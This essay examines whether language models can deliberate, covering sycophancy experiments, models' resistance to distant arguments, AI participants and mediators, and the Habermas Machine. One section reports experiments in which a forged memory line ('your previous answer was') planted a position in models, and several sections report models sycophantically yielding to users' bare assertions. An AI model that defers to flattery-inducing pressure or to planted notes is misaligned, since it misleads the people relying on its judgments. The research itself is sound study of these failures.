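Shapira and colleagues examined how models respond to the same claim from different sources. They used four larger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence backing a plausible wrong answer. They attributed that sentence to the user, an acquaintance of the user, an expert, a textbook or several independent sources.

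The models followed the user more often than the acquaintance, but they followed credible sources far more often than either. They also adopted a source's answer more often when the researchers described the source as right 90% of the time rather than 20%. When a user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the source's. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is a failure within a broader, mostly useful process they call in-context updating, in which the model revises its answer in response to information in its input. The failure is that the model gives the user's bare assertion too much weight.

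If that is right, models that resist users may also resist better sources, which is what the researchers found. On half of the questions compared, the model had first answered incorrectly and the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it made little distinction between an unsupported opinion and a textbook, so neither model is clearly the better choice for a forum.

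However, a sentence such as "a professor says the answer is C" contains no argument. These experiments mainly show that models respond to signs of credibility, and any resident can claim that a professor agrees with them. Habermas wanted participants to yield to the better argument rather than to a title.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested how models respond to actual arguments about moral questions. They asked eight models to answer 78 dilemmas, such as whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm, on a seven-point scale. They then gave each model an argument for a different position and measured how the probability it assigned to each point on the scale changed.

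The models moved much more readily toward nearby positions than toward distant ones. When the argument supported a position one or two points away, the average answer moved 30 to 50% of the way there. At four or more points, it moved only 7 to 24% of the way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never moved to the recommended position in 157 trials at that distance. The difference does not seem to arise because the arguments for distant positions were weaker. A separate model rated each argument's persuasiveness without knowing the distance, and controlling for its ratings and a few other features of the text changed the effect by at most 19%. The pattern did not appear on 17 factual questions.

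Wang and Koch write that a claim's proximity to what a listener already believes is not evidence for it. That may be slightly too strict, because a listener who suspects that a speaker is unreliable has some reason to discount claims far from her own beliefs. But the effect in a forum is still uncomfortable, because the resident who disagrees most with the model's starting answer moves it least, even when her argument is as good as anyone else's, and she had no part in the training that produced that answer.

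In another experiment, Wang and Koch had three copies of a model argue with a fourth from assigned positions. Five stronger models became more confident in their first answer even when two of the three copies opposed it. When all three opposed it, these models lost most of their confidence in that answer in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for two weaker models. This resistance to a majority may not show independence, because three of the five gained more confidence when they had one ally against two opponents than when everyone agreed with them, and it is hard to see what reason could justify that. In an assembly, the number of people who hold a view can be weak evidence for it if they reached it separately. Here the researchers had assigned the positions, so the number of copies holding a view was not evidence for it.

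### What stored notes carry over

When a product "remembers" an earlier conversation, it typically adds a line of text to the model's input. Wang and Koch ran a similar experiment, though not on a commercial memory feature. They gave models the text "Note that your previous answer was", followed by a position the model had not preferred. For comparison, they presented the same position as one that some people think is reasonable.

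The false memory worked very well on older models. GPT-4o came to favor the planted position over its real preference in 90% of cases, compared with 29% for the suggestion. In the five newer models, the false memory worked in only 12 to 42% of cases. Most of the effect came from the word "your". In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o adopted the planted position 81% of the time with the full sentence and 13% of the time without that word.

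The researchers then started a new exchange, repeated the planted line and added an argument for the model's original preference. In cases where the false memory or suggestion had worked, GPT-5.4 still favored the planted position 27% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 47% of the time, and the small model Qwen-2.5 86% of the time.

Stored notes can therefore make a change last, whether the change was good or bad. The model has no separate memory to check a note against, so it can't tell a genuine record from a forged one. A note containing only "you now oppose the closure" also omits the study that justified the change. If the note included the study, the model could at least weigh the evidence again when somebody challenged the change. Notes also affect only the conversations in which the organizers or the product include them.

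### What the developer can change

A developer can train a model further to try to make it less sycophantic. Ma and colleagues did this with direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of replies and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better reply in each pair more likely. One version of the training favored replies that kept a correct answer under pressure, another favored replies that corrected a wrong answer after evidence, and a third combined the two.

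Training against pressure often made models less responsive to evidence as well. In fact-checking, Llama-3.1 dropped correct answers 33 percentage points less often after this training, but it also corrected wrong ones 49 to 54 points less often. In algebra, training Llama-3.1 to use evidence raised its correction rate by 15 points, but also raised its rate of giving in to pressure by 12. Qwen3 gave in more often on all four sets of questions after training against pressure.

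Combined training did better, but it improved both abilities on only one to three of the four sets, depending on the model. On questions about obscure subjects, it reduced Llama-3.1's rate of giving in by 47 points and raised its correction rate by 13 to 20 points, so developers do not always have to give up one ability for the other.

The two behaviors seem to depend on some of the same parts of the model. On the questions about misconceptions, Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons most involved in dropping correct answers and the 50 most involved in correcting wrong ones. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 neurons were on both lists. Shapira and colleagues found something similar when they set to zero 1,000 of the billions of parameters in two small models, choosing the parameters using only examples of sycophancy. Sycophancy fell and general performance stayed close to normal, but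 the models also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. Instructing models to defer less to users had the same side effect, including in the four larger models.

These findings suggest that organizers choosing a model should consider how well it distinguishes pressure from evidence, as well as its sycophancy score. It is uncertain how far the results on training and internal mechanisms apply to the largest models, because the researchers could run those experiments only on models whose parameters they could access.

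It is also unclear how much residents should want to change the trained model. If a study shows that closures of this kind rarely cut accidents, the developer has good reason to include it in later training. But the owner's argument about her ten o'clock delivery concerns one street, and if it changed the model's parameters, it would affect the system's answers in towns with different shops and deliveries. A lasting change made for local reasons like hers probably belongs in a note that stays with the town. Residents who have general reasons for a change still depend on the developer, which has no duty to listen to them.

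### Questions with no answer key

The two-turn test begins by sorting first answers into correct and incorrect. Nobody can sort answers to "Should the town close the street?" that way, because the answer depends on how much weight people give to quiet, trade and access. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, points out that developers have the same problem. Much recent progress in model reasoning has come from training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Researchers acknowledge that this method does not readily extend to questions of value.

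Existing tests of moral competence don't fill the gap. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments in carefully chosen scenarios. RIET Lab, which designs such evaluations, distinguishes what a model appears to value from whether it can identify the morally relevant features of a case, apply a principle and justify the result. Most tests measure only what a model appears to value. Researchers can also simply record how verdicts change. *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025) describes an experiment in which three models assigned blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit, with the models answering either simultaneously or in turn.

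A changed verdict, though, doesn't show whether a reason changed it.

Researchers can still test part of the definition without knowing the right decision about the street, because that decision does not depend on whether a remark begins with "your previous answer was" or on how many copies of a model repeat the remark. Wang and Koch's experiments already measure insensitivity to this kind of pressure.

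It is harder to show that good reasons do move the model. One possible test is to compare how its answers change with how people's answers change. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used data from America in One Room, a 2019 Deliberative Poll of just over 500 American voters. They instructed five models to answer as those voters, based on 13 attributes such as party, age and income. They then compared how the models' answers changed after reading balanced briefing materials with how the real voters' answers changed.

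No model's change in hostility matched the voters'. The voters' hostility, measured from 0 to 10 with questions such as whether political opponents are thinking clearly, fell by 0.21 points. It fell by 1.04 to 1.42 points in three models, hardly changed in DeepSeek V3, and rose by half a point in GPT-5.1. When the researchers replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A shift that large after irrelevant reading suggests that much of the movement was not a response to reasons.

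This comparison has its own problems. The voters had also deliberated with one another, while the models in the main test only read. The models were playing other people, so the results are weak evidence of how they would revise answers given in their own role. People may also change their minds too little or for poor reasons, in which case a model that responded better to arguments than the average voter would fail the test.

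Another option is for people to agree on which side a reason supports, even if they disagree on the decision. Residents on both sides of the street question could probably accept that news of slower ambulances counts against the closure and that an alternative ambulance route weakens that objection. A panel could write down such judgments in advance. Researchers could then check whether a model's position shifts in the agreed direction when they give it the news, and stays the same when they give it an irrelevant text of equal length. This would help distinguish responsiveness from noise, though it would not determine how far the model's position should shift.

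### Scores on the Deliberative Reason Index

The Deliberative Reason Index also does not require a correct decision, since it measures whether people's agreement about considerations matches their agreement about options. Its developers, Veri and Niemeyer, applied it to language models in *Triage Against the Machine*. They used the regulation of human genome editing as their case because it is scientifically and morally complex. They conclude that AI does well on specific matters but "dramatically fails to match human deliberation". In their account, models either miss the shared framework that people use to connect considerations with options, or fail to bring the relevant considerations together as people do.

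The ZDA, a center for democracy research in Aarau, Switzerland, is the project's home institution and describes the design in *Triage against the Machine*. The researchers planned to simulate deliberation without dialogue, with role-playing and with dialogue. They wanted to measure "reciprocity of reasons", meaning that a group works out together which reasons are relevant, and "reflectivity of reasons", meaning that it builds those reasons into its decision. Together, these measures are closer to mutual justification and its results than to openness to persuasion.

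Veri and Niemeyer explain the failure by arguing that human reason works best in groups, while AI follows a classic model of step-by-step logic. That explanation is doubtful for language models, which don't work through syllogisms. The measured gap could be real even if the explanation is wrong.

Flechtner reports scores from a larger study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri, who compared 54 models with 526 people across 24 past deliberations. On an index from −1 to 1, the models averaged 0.18 and the people 0.34, and people did better in 19 of the 24 cases. People consistently outperformed 23 of the models but scored about the same as the other 31. Newer models and those built for reasoning did not do systematically better.

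The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models. The people had deliberated before they filled in the questionnaire, but the models had no access to the discussions. The researchers scored each model against the human answers from the same case, so a model with a coherent but unusual way of connecting considerations to options could get a low score. The result shows that many models do not reason as the assembly members did. This is a serious problem for a delegate, but less obviously a problem for a participant whose job is to raise new points.

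Flechtner's own experiments come closer to testing persuasion, because the models answered the questionnaire before and after a discussion. Groups of five discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. When the groups had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their index rose by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The largest gain, about 0.24, came on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on Swiss health care reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. *Can LLMs deliberate?* reports that the discussions still scored 2.94 on an automated measure of discourse quality, close to the 2.98 for human deliberation.

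In a small pilot, Flechtner gave the models contrasting viewpoints drawn from real participants. After discussion, the models agreed more about considerations but no more about options, whereas people had converged on both, and more on options. Flechtner infers that models adjust their values to fit their policy preferences. The data don't support this very well, because such adjustment should have raised the index, which instead fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance. A simpler reading is that the models accepted one another's points without letting them affect how they ranked the options.

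Models may still gain from discussion. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that discussion among models from different companies improved their collective judgment and that individual models kept some of the benefit in their own later answers.

### Imitation and conduct

One might object that even a perfect score would show only an imitation of being persuaded. Models learn from human writing, in which people who hear a strong argument often say that they hadn't thought of it that way. A model can produce that sentence without anything resembling a change of mind. Flechtner borrows the term "facsimile problem" for the worry that models imitate reasoning without real understanding. For example, researchers writing in Scientific American asked models and people to judge the reliability of news headlines and explain why. The verdicts were often similar, but the models'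 explanations followed patterns in language, while people referred to outside facts, past events and experience.

The natural reply is that forums also judge people by their conduct. The Discourse Quality Index has no score for sincerity, and the shop owner's neighbors can judge her sincerity only by what she does later. If residents don't have to prove what they are thinking, it seems arbitrary to demand such proof from a machine.

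This reply is sound but incomplete. When the owner concedes a point about ambulances, listeners reasonably expect her to remember it and apply it to the next street, because people generally do. There is less evidence to support expecting this of models. Flechtner's model groups talked almost as well as people but showed much smaller gains in shared reasoning. A polite concession is therefore weaker evidence of openness to persuasion from a model than from a neighbor, and a forum that judges both by conduct should want to see more such conduct from the model.

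Some of that conduct can be tested. Shapira and colleagues checked whether models agree with users merely to please them. They told the model either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. This counts against the idea that the model agrees merely to please the user, although it doesn't establish that the model understood anything.

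The philosopher Robert Brandom offers a more demanding standard, which Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* applies to a short answer from Claude. On Brandom's view, someone who gives a reason takes on commitments. If these conflict, the speaker loses the right to assert them and has to repair or withdraw what they said. This is still a standard of conduct, but it covers what the speaker does after giving a reason. If an AI participant grants that ambulances matter and twenty minutes later supports a recommendation that ignores them, members can point out the conflict and see how it responds. They can do this across conversations only if somebody has kept a record. Whether a system can really take on a commitment, or only behave as if it had, depends on whether it is an agent that can have obligations to others.

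Organizers can test a model's openness to persuasion by replaying the discussion several times with a single argument removed, which they could never do with a person. If the model reaches the same new position without the argument it had given as its reason for changing, that argument was not what changed its answer.

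## Whether an AI can be an equal partner in deliberation

Residents might have no reason to treat a language model as one of themselves even if it passed every test of openness to persuasion, because equal standing is a separate requirement.

Those who deny that an AI can be an equal partner argue that partners must be able to support what they say by drawing on a world they share with their listeners, and must be able to question the norms they act on. They also argue that partners must live under the resulting law and answer for their words. Each requirement gives some reason to doubt that chatbots qualify, but each also risks excluding people whom forums want to hear.

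### Backing up a claim from a shared world

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Habermas added communicative competence, the know-how people need to address others and understand what others say to them. Monti grants that chatbots perform impressively but denies that they have full communicative competence, which he says depends on ties to the world outside language.

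Monti applies Habermas's three validity claims. A claim to truth rests on the speaker's relation to the natural world, a claim to rightness on her relations with other people, and a claim to sincerity on her relation to her own inner life. The shop owner has all three relations. She has watched the vans arrive at ten, she has dealt with her neighbors for years, and she knows whether she dislikes the mayor. On Monti's account, a chatbot that defends morning deliveries has none of them. Its statements have only a statistical connection to what people wrote in its training text. It has no relations with other people, and no inner states that its later behavior could confirm. Monti calls such systems "linguistic machines", which perform like partners in a conversation without being agents in it.

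Monti considers a partial remedy, building chatbots that show which training sources most influenced a statement, and how. This would at least treat the resident as someone who deserves an explanation. Monti thinks it would still fall short, because a person who explains herself badly can in principle draw on her experience to do better, and a chatbot can't. A simpler problem is that a resident who asks "Why should I believe that?" wants a reason, and a list of influential documents only shows where the statement came from.

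The best objection to this premise is that people in assemblies also make many claims they can't back up from experience. The traffic engineer may never have stood on the street. Most members repeat what they read in the briefing or heard from a speaker. Nobody minds, because someone other than the speaker can show that a factual claim is true. If a chatbot says the vans come at ten, a delivery note settles the question just as it would if the owner had said so. Residents can also examine a claim about fairness, such as "a rule that keeps one man from the pharmacy needs a strong justification", without asking who thought of it.

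Monti could reply that the residents are then doing the reasoning themselves. Following Habermas, he holds that people understand reasons only by taking them seriously as reasons, and that they read machine-written text as if its author had reasons. That seems right, but he would be conceding that residents can test a chatbot's arguments and benefit from them.

In an earlier paper, *AI Enters Public Discourse*, Monti (2024) discusses Habermas's idea that individual minds develop under the influence of a shared stock of symbols and meanings, the "objective mind". Developers train language models on much the same stock. Monti concluded that humans and AI systems look entirely different to an outside observer but much less so to someone talking with them. He found no sign, however, that this training produces a subject with a sense of itself.

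The premise is strongest where a statement depends on who makes it. "I waited nineteen minutes for an ambulance" carries weight in an assembly because the speaker did wait. If a chatbot said the same about itself, the statement would be false. Connecting the system to the street's traffic sensors would let it check some facts directly, which Monti assumes such systems can't do, but it still wouldn't have waited for an ambulance.

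### Questioning the norms one acts on

Chatbots adapt to their users, for instance by correcting a mistake or changing their tone. But Monti argues that they can't question the guidelines they run on, which developers impose and often don't disclose. If a developer bans certain words, he writes, the chatbot can't use them, contest the ban or revise the norm behind it. Suppose the supplier of the assembly's system had blocked any mention of the mayor's property on the street. A resident couldn't get the system to discuss it, however good their reasons for asking.

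Monti is most concerned about how such norms affect the people talking to the AI. He borrows the idea of value capture from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. In value capture, someone with rich or half-formed values enters a setting that offers a ready-made, usually simplified version of them, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. A chatbot could do this through its choice of words. If it always described the closure as "lost access", residents who arrived vaguely uneasy might come to understand their unease in those terms. Because the chatbot can adjust its wording to each person, the effect could be subtler than that of a crude score or slogan. Monti counts this as a risk of domination, which the political philosopher Philip Pettit defines as a capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's choices. If a developer filters political opinions, the people affected have no say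 in the filter.

Monti's description of the banned words is partly out of date, or at least too general. An output filter will stop a model from using a word, but a written instruction may not. Models can also argue against a rule, including one in their own instructions, unless something blocks that, but they can't change the rule, however good their argument. Some developers don't rely only on prohibitions. The constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude tells it to judge, reason and imagine. A Prindle Institute commentary calls this a bet that it is worth acting as if Claude can do these things, whether or not it really can, because it often produces the right kinds of moral answers. The commentary also warns against assuming that such systems are virtuous. But Anthropic wrote the constitution, and the town had no part in it.

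The harder objection is that people don't choose the norms they grow up with either. Habermas himself accepts that people absorb their moral intuitions through upbringing. If getting norms from someone else disqualifies a speaker, it also disqualifies the resident who opposes a Sunday market because of convictions he took from his parents and his church.

Habermas partly answers this question in his writing on genetic engineering, which Monti discussed in 2024. Habermas observes that until now "only persons born, not persons made" have taken part in social life. People whose parents had chosen their genes would be permanently unequal to their designers, because the two could never exchange roles. Monti reads Habermas as contrasting this with education, which lets a child grow into a free participant in her culture's conversations.

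But a genetically designed woman would be as fit as anyone to sit in the assembly, because she could tell her parents what she thought of their choice and live in a way they never intended. So having norms installed by someone else can't in itself disqualify a participant. The disqualifying condition, which chatbots now meet, must be having no way to challenge those who installed the norms and no life of one's own in which to depart from them.

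One possible remedy is to let the residents do the questioning. *Emancipation cannot be programmed* argues that developers of tools for online deliberation don't build them democratically or open them to citizens' scrutiny, and it recommends ways to democratize the design of chatbots that act as facilitators. If the assembly could read the system's instructions and amend them by vote, that would remove much of Monti's worry about domination. It would also make the system less of a partner, since no equal member lets the others rewrite her convictions by majority. An AI whose norms the members control is probably the better choice for a town, but it would be a tool rather than an equal partner.

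### Living under the law and answering for one's words

Gutmann and Thompson hold that citizens owe one another reasons because they impose laws on one another. The duty is weighty because officials enforce those laws, and forcing someone to obey a law wrongs them unless the lawmakers can justify it to them. The duty is also mutual because citizens who vote for a law must live under it too, as when someone who votes to close a street to cars can no longer drive home along it.

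An AI participant neither owes nor receives reasons on this basis. The council can't fine it for driving down the street, and it will never need an ambulance, so residents have no coercion to justify to it. Rawls's criterion of reciprocity also requires participants to be willing to live under their own proposals, and the AI can't offer residents that willingness.

Among people, though, being bound by a particular law is a poor test of who should help decide it. Men sat in Ireland's Citizens' Assembly when it considered abortion restrictions that would never apply to their own bodies. A tourist must obey the closure for an afternoon, but nobody thinks he should help decide it. The premise is more plausible when applied to the whole body of law over time. The men in the assembly live under Irish law and can expect other rules to burden them, whereas no law ever burdens an AI system.

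Some theorists hold the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects, whether or not it binds them. It would include a shopkeeper in the next town who stands to gain customers from the street closure, but it gives a chatbot little claim to a say unless the closure can make the chatbot's existence better or worse. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, connects the principle with the demand that decisions about technology reflect the preferences of the groups it affects, even if they never use it. On that reading, residents have a much stronger claim to a say over the chatbot than the chatbot has to a say over the street.

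The other half of the premise is answerability. In a passage that Monti quotes, Habermas describes persons by their ability to account for themselves to others. If the shop owner tells the assembly that the closure will ruin her and opens a second shop on the street a year later, her neighbors will ask about it, and she will have to explain herself or lose their trust. If a chatbot makes a false prediction, its developer can correct it and the organizers can stop using it. But the chatbot has no reputation that matters to it and nothing to make amends with, so correcting it is closer to repairing a device than to holding a person accountable.

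Someone else could answer for what an AI participant says. Monti argued in 2024 that the people who develop, use and spread these systems are collectively responsible for disclosing AI authorship and for checking and settling the claims the systems make. Such arrangements are common. A company has no conscience, so its directors answer for it, and parents pay for a window their child breaks. If a named person answered for everything an AI participant said, residents would lose little by letting it speak.

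This argument is a good reason not to exclude AI from deliberation, but it is a weaker reply to the claim that an AI is not an equal, because it makes someone else answerable in the AI's place. It also requires a specific person or organization to be answerable, because when a developer, a council and a thousand users share responsibility, each can say the others are responsible.

### Testing the premises on people

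The table applies the premises to four people who might speak about the street, and to a chatbot.

| Participant | Speaks from a shared world | Can question own norms | Bound by the closure | Answers for what they say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident without citizenship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Six-year-old resident | Yes | Barely | Yes | Barely |
| Retail chain's paid spokeswoman | Yes | Yes, but not on the job | Only when she visits | Yes |
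| Traffic engineer in another city | Partly, through data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbot | Only through what others wrote | No | No | No, though its operator might |

The resident without citizenship meets every condition, even if she can't legally vote. Excluding chatbots because they aren't citizens would mean excluding her too, even though, on these premises, the town seems to owe her a place.

The assembly wants to hear from the engineer even though she will never live under the closure. She informs the members, who then decide. Being bound by the law is therefore a plausible condition for helping to decide, but not for speaking. If the first premise required personal experience, it would also bar her from speaking about anything she knows from other people's traffic counts.

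The spokeswoman most resembles a chatbot, since somebody else decides what she says. A premise that admits only speakers who can change their position on the spot would exclude her, along with politicians who follow a party line. Forums tolerate her because the members know who pays her. Unlike a chatbot, she can resign if the chain asks her to lie, and if she lies anyway, people will remember that she did.

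A six-year-old can't yet examine her norms or be held responsible for much, but adults still owe her some explanation of why her route to school has changed. Habermas says people gradually acquire the status of members by taking part in the exchange of reasons. Adults reason with a child partly because that is how she learns to reason with them. This reason doesn't apply to a chatbot, because residents can't raise it as they would a child by talking to it.

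Answerability excludes the fewest people of any condition. Of the four people, only the child fails it, and hardly anyone would call her an equal partner in traffic policy. The case against an AI as an equal is therefore safest if it rests on answerability. The conditions about experience and norms must be read loosely to avoid excluding people, which makes them less decisive against machines.

### Reasons without equal standing

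A defender of AI partners could accept all this and still ask why people must be equals to exchange reasons. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on three reasons the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave for engaging with opposing views. The other view may be true, it may be wrong but contain part of the truth, or it may be wholly wrong, in which case arguing with it still teaches people why they hold their own. These benefits don't depend on the opponent's standing or require the two sides to converge.

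Mill supports this argument only in part. In *On Liberty* he also insists that people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them and defend them in earnest, and a chatbot doesn't meet that description. But he adds that where no such opponents exist, people must imagine them and supply them with the best arguments a devil's advocate could find. A machine could do that, though in most towns real opponents live nearby.

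*Bridging the Divide* (Willis and two co-authors, 2026) proposes language models as "low-risk epistemic spaces", where people can test reasons and rehearse arguments without the personal risks of quarreling with another person. The paper distinguishes socially fraught disagreements, which people could discuss productively but avoid because of those risks, from deep ones, in which the two sides reason from different frameworks. For fraught disagreements, a model lowers the risk to reputation and feelings. It can also take over explaining that otherwise falls on marginalized people, so that a woman with a bad hip, for example, would not have to describe her walk to the pharmacy to every cyclist who had never thought about it. For deep disagreements, a model can point out the difference in frameworks and carry information between people who have an incentive to mislead each other.

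This is the strongest form of the case because it treats the lack of equality as an advantage. A cyclist can try out a clumsy argument on a chatbot without a neighbor thinking less of him, though much of that advantage would disappear if the council could read the conversation. Willis and his co-authors nevertheless say that talking to a model will never properly substitute for democratic dialogue.

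Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have built a prototype for such conversations, called CONSIDER, using the language model Llama-3. The user picks a contested topic, such as immigration or abortion, and narrows it to a concrete question. One AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for the user to confirm or amend. A separate agent then writes a profile of an opponent, including core values and commitments the opponent will not give up. Another agent then argues with the user from this profile. The designers fixed the profile before the argument so that the opponent wouldn't drift toward the user's wording or merely invert it. At the end, other models analyze where the two sides agreed, where they differed, and how far the user acknowledged uncertainty.

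CONSIDER aims to clarify users' values, not to moderate them. Its designers point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale after talking to a chatbot may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferential. They have not yet tested whether the tool achieves its aim. Sixteen experts who tried it in February 2026 helped identify risks. Users might come to prefer the machine to people, treat the exchange as a contest to win, become more fixed in their views, or gradually adopt the system's way of describing what they believe. The last risk is close to Monti's value capture and is greatest when the system summarizes the user's position.

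*Bridging Divides and Building Resilience*, a published reply to Willis, raises three doubts about the rehearsal space. People may be unwilling to use it, what they practice there may not carry over to real discussions, and they may still fear the professional and social consequences of speaking in public. The last doubt seems the most serious, because a private rehearsal changes only the speaker, not her audience.

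Other proposals also place AI outside the decision. Delacroix (2025) wants specialized interfaces to provide "transitional" spaces between private intuition and public deliberation, in which a system's expressions of uncertainty encourage people to explore tentative thoughts. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions but use them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and form opinions. This division fits the premises fairly well, because someone who is only working out what she thinks doesn't yet need a partner who will live under the law with her.

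### A seat for missing interests

A bolder proposal is to make the AI a participant in deliberation. In *Chatbot Democracy*, Croce (2025) considers chatbots that help people reach government services and facilitate deliberation, and suggests that they could act as "posthuman representatives" in a deliberative process. *Filling the Empty Chair* (2025) describes how AI personas could serve as digital representatives in Rotterdam's municipal processes. Such a persona would express the perspective of a group or interest, whereas a delegate acts for one person.

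The argument for giving an AI persona a seat is that the assembly's 36 members may include nobody who is housebound, and they may never think of housebound people if nobody speaks for them. An imperfect voice seems better than none, and human advocates for absent groups are also imperfect and often unelected. *Citizen participation and technology* urges theorists of deliberation to pay more attention to the material side of democratic processes and to be more critical of expertise. Both apply here because a talking persona in a chair can persuade members that they have heard from housebound people when they have heard a designer's idea of them.

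Flechtner points out that these proposals assume a model told to adopt a perspective will weigh trade-offs as someone who holds it would, and will also take in what the others say. He reports evidence against both assumptions. Groups of five models started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies, measured by the distance between survey answers (about 6.5 against 18.8). Mixing models from different companies raised the models' score only to about 9.5. In the transcripts, the models rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly elaborated different parts of a shared one.

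Better instructions can supply the missing variety. In his pilot, Flechtner sorted the answers of real assembly members into five clusters per topic and had a model turn each cluster into a written value profile. Groups with these profiles started with a diversity of 27.7, well above the human figure, although their discussions still didn't develop as human ones do. But this method required real people to fill in a questionnaire first. A town that wants a persona for its housebound residents would first have to find them and ask for their views, and it could then also read their answers aloud or bring some of them in by video.

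Young's objection to swapping places also applies, because a persona built from general text is still an imagined version of someone else's experience, like the councillor's idea of having a bad hip, though it draws on more sources. People who don't exist yet, such as the street's residents in 2070, can't be asked, so the only alternative to a persona is for other people to imagine their views. The case for giving a persona a seat is stronger here, as long as members treat what it says as a list of things to consider and not as anybody's consent.

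### What citizens owe an AI's arguments

Suppose an AI participant points out that a man who can't walk far will have no way to reach the pharmacy, and the members ignore the point. They have wronged the man, not the AI, because they owe him a decision that takes his situation into account. They would owe him the same if the point had come in an anonymous letter.

A hearing, by contrast, includes a turn to speak, attention, a reply and a chance to respond to that reply. Residents owe each other a hearing because each has the standing to demand reasons. Jungherr (2025) stresses that deliberation also gives people voice and recognition in collective decisions, and that it loses legitimacy if some groups stay away because AI makes them uncomfortable. A chatbot does not lose voice or recognition when it misses a turn, so members may interrupt it, or switch it off because a nervous member would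 speak more freely without it.

The difference matters in practice because an AI system can produce arguments far faster than members can consider them. If members had to consider every one, whoever ran the system could use up the whole meeting. One workable rule would require members to consider an AI's argument only once one of them adopts it. The argument would then have a speaker accountable for it. She could say why she thinks it matters and withdraw it if it fails, and her neighbors could hold her to it later. Members may not adopt a point that serves only absent people, so a facilitator could have the job of adopting such points.

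Members shouldn't reject a sound argument just because a machine produced it. But they have reason to ask what the system left out, since a developer or organizer may have influenced which considerations it raises. They should also treat its arguments differently from its factual reports. Anyone can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but if the system reports that accidents fell by a third in a similar town, members should believe that report only as far as its source and the system's record justify.

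Flechtner makes a related distinction between tools, whose output people use in their own reasoning, and epistemic agents, whose contributions carry weight as reasoning in their own right. He argues that current models qualify only as tools. His test is whether people engage with the system as a conversation partner, and he thinks anyone who tries to argue with a model or convince it about a contested question already treats it as an agent. This test is too strict, because a resident can argue with a chatbot to find the weak points in her own case without giving its opinion any weight, much as a chess player practices against a program.

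How people treat an AI in deliberation may shape their habits, even if they have no duties to it. In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly asks what people may lose and gain in their experience of citizenship when machines become partners in deliberation, a question he thinks scholars have neglected in favor of AI's effects on governance. Someone who spends months deliberating with a machine he can silence at will might grow less patient with his neighbors. If so, participants have a reason to be courteous to the machine for their neighbors' sake.

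This assumes that a chatbot has no interests that a law could harm. If a future system did, residents would owe it some justification even if it could not answer for itself, as they do the six-year-old. Under the all-affected principle, it would also have a claim to have someone speak for it.

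## AI mediators and the Habermas Machine

Being open to persuasion about the shopping street's closure would make an AI mediator worse at its job. Such openness might seem especially important in a mediator, because it drafts a statement for residents to put their names to, and they can't ignore the wording as they could an AI participant's argument.

### What a mediator owes

Suppose the shop owner sends the system the most convincing argument about the street. An AI participant should shift toward her view as far as her reasons justify. If a mediator did the same, it would start drafting for her side, and the members who disagree with her would no longer have a neutral drafter. A mediator doesn't need to be open to persuasion about the street because it doesn't need an opinion on it.

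Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, note that people commonly expect human mediators to stay neutral and to help the parties settle voluntarily instead of imposing a solution. A mediator that drafts a text must therefore give every member's position the same care and be ready to revise its draft when members object.

A mediator's readiness to revise looks like a participant's openness to persuasion, but it responds to different evidence. If a resident types "I can't accept the second sentence" and gives no reason, an AI participant should hardly change its view, because her objection is almost no evidence about whether the closure would cut accidents. The objection is still excellent evidence that she rejects the sentence, which is what a mediator needs to know, so a mediator can give way to it without being sycophantic. The mediator makes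 a mistake if it gives way further to one member than to another because she complains more often or writes better. Organizers could test for this by submitting equally strong complaints from a supporter and an opponent of the closure and comparing how much the draft changes.

An AI mediator needs to be both impartial and willing to revise its drafts. A mediator that always chose the midpoint between the two camps would be impartial in a sense, but no objection could improve its drafts. Nobody could trust the statement, though, if the mediator rewrote it for whoever had complained last.

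### From opinions to a group statement

The Habermas Machine automates an older practice called caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party privately and then proposes something she thinks they can all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure, which they tested on groups of about five. On the street question it would run like this:

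1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A second model reads one member's opinion at a time and predicts how that member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A vote-counting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners, usually four.
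5. The members rank these winners themselves, and the same rule picks one. Each member then privately writes a critique of it.
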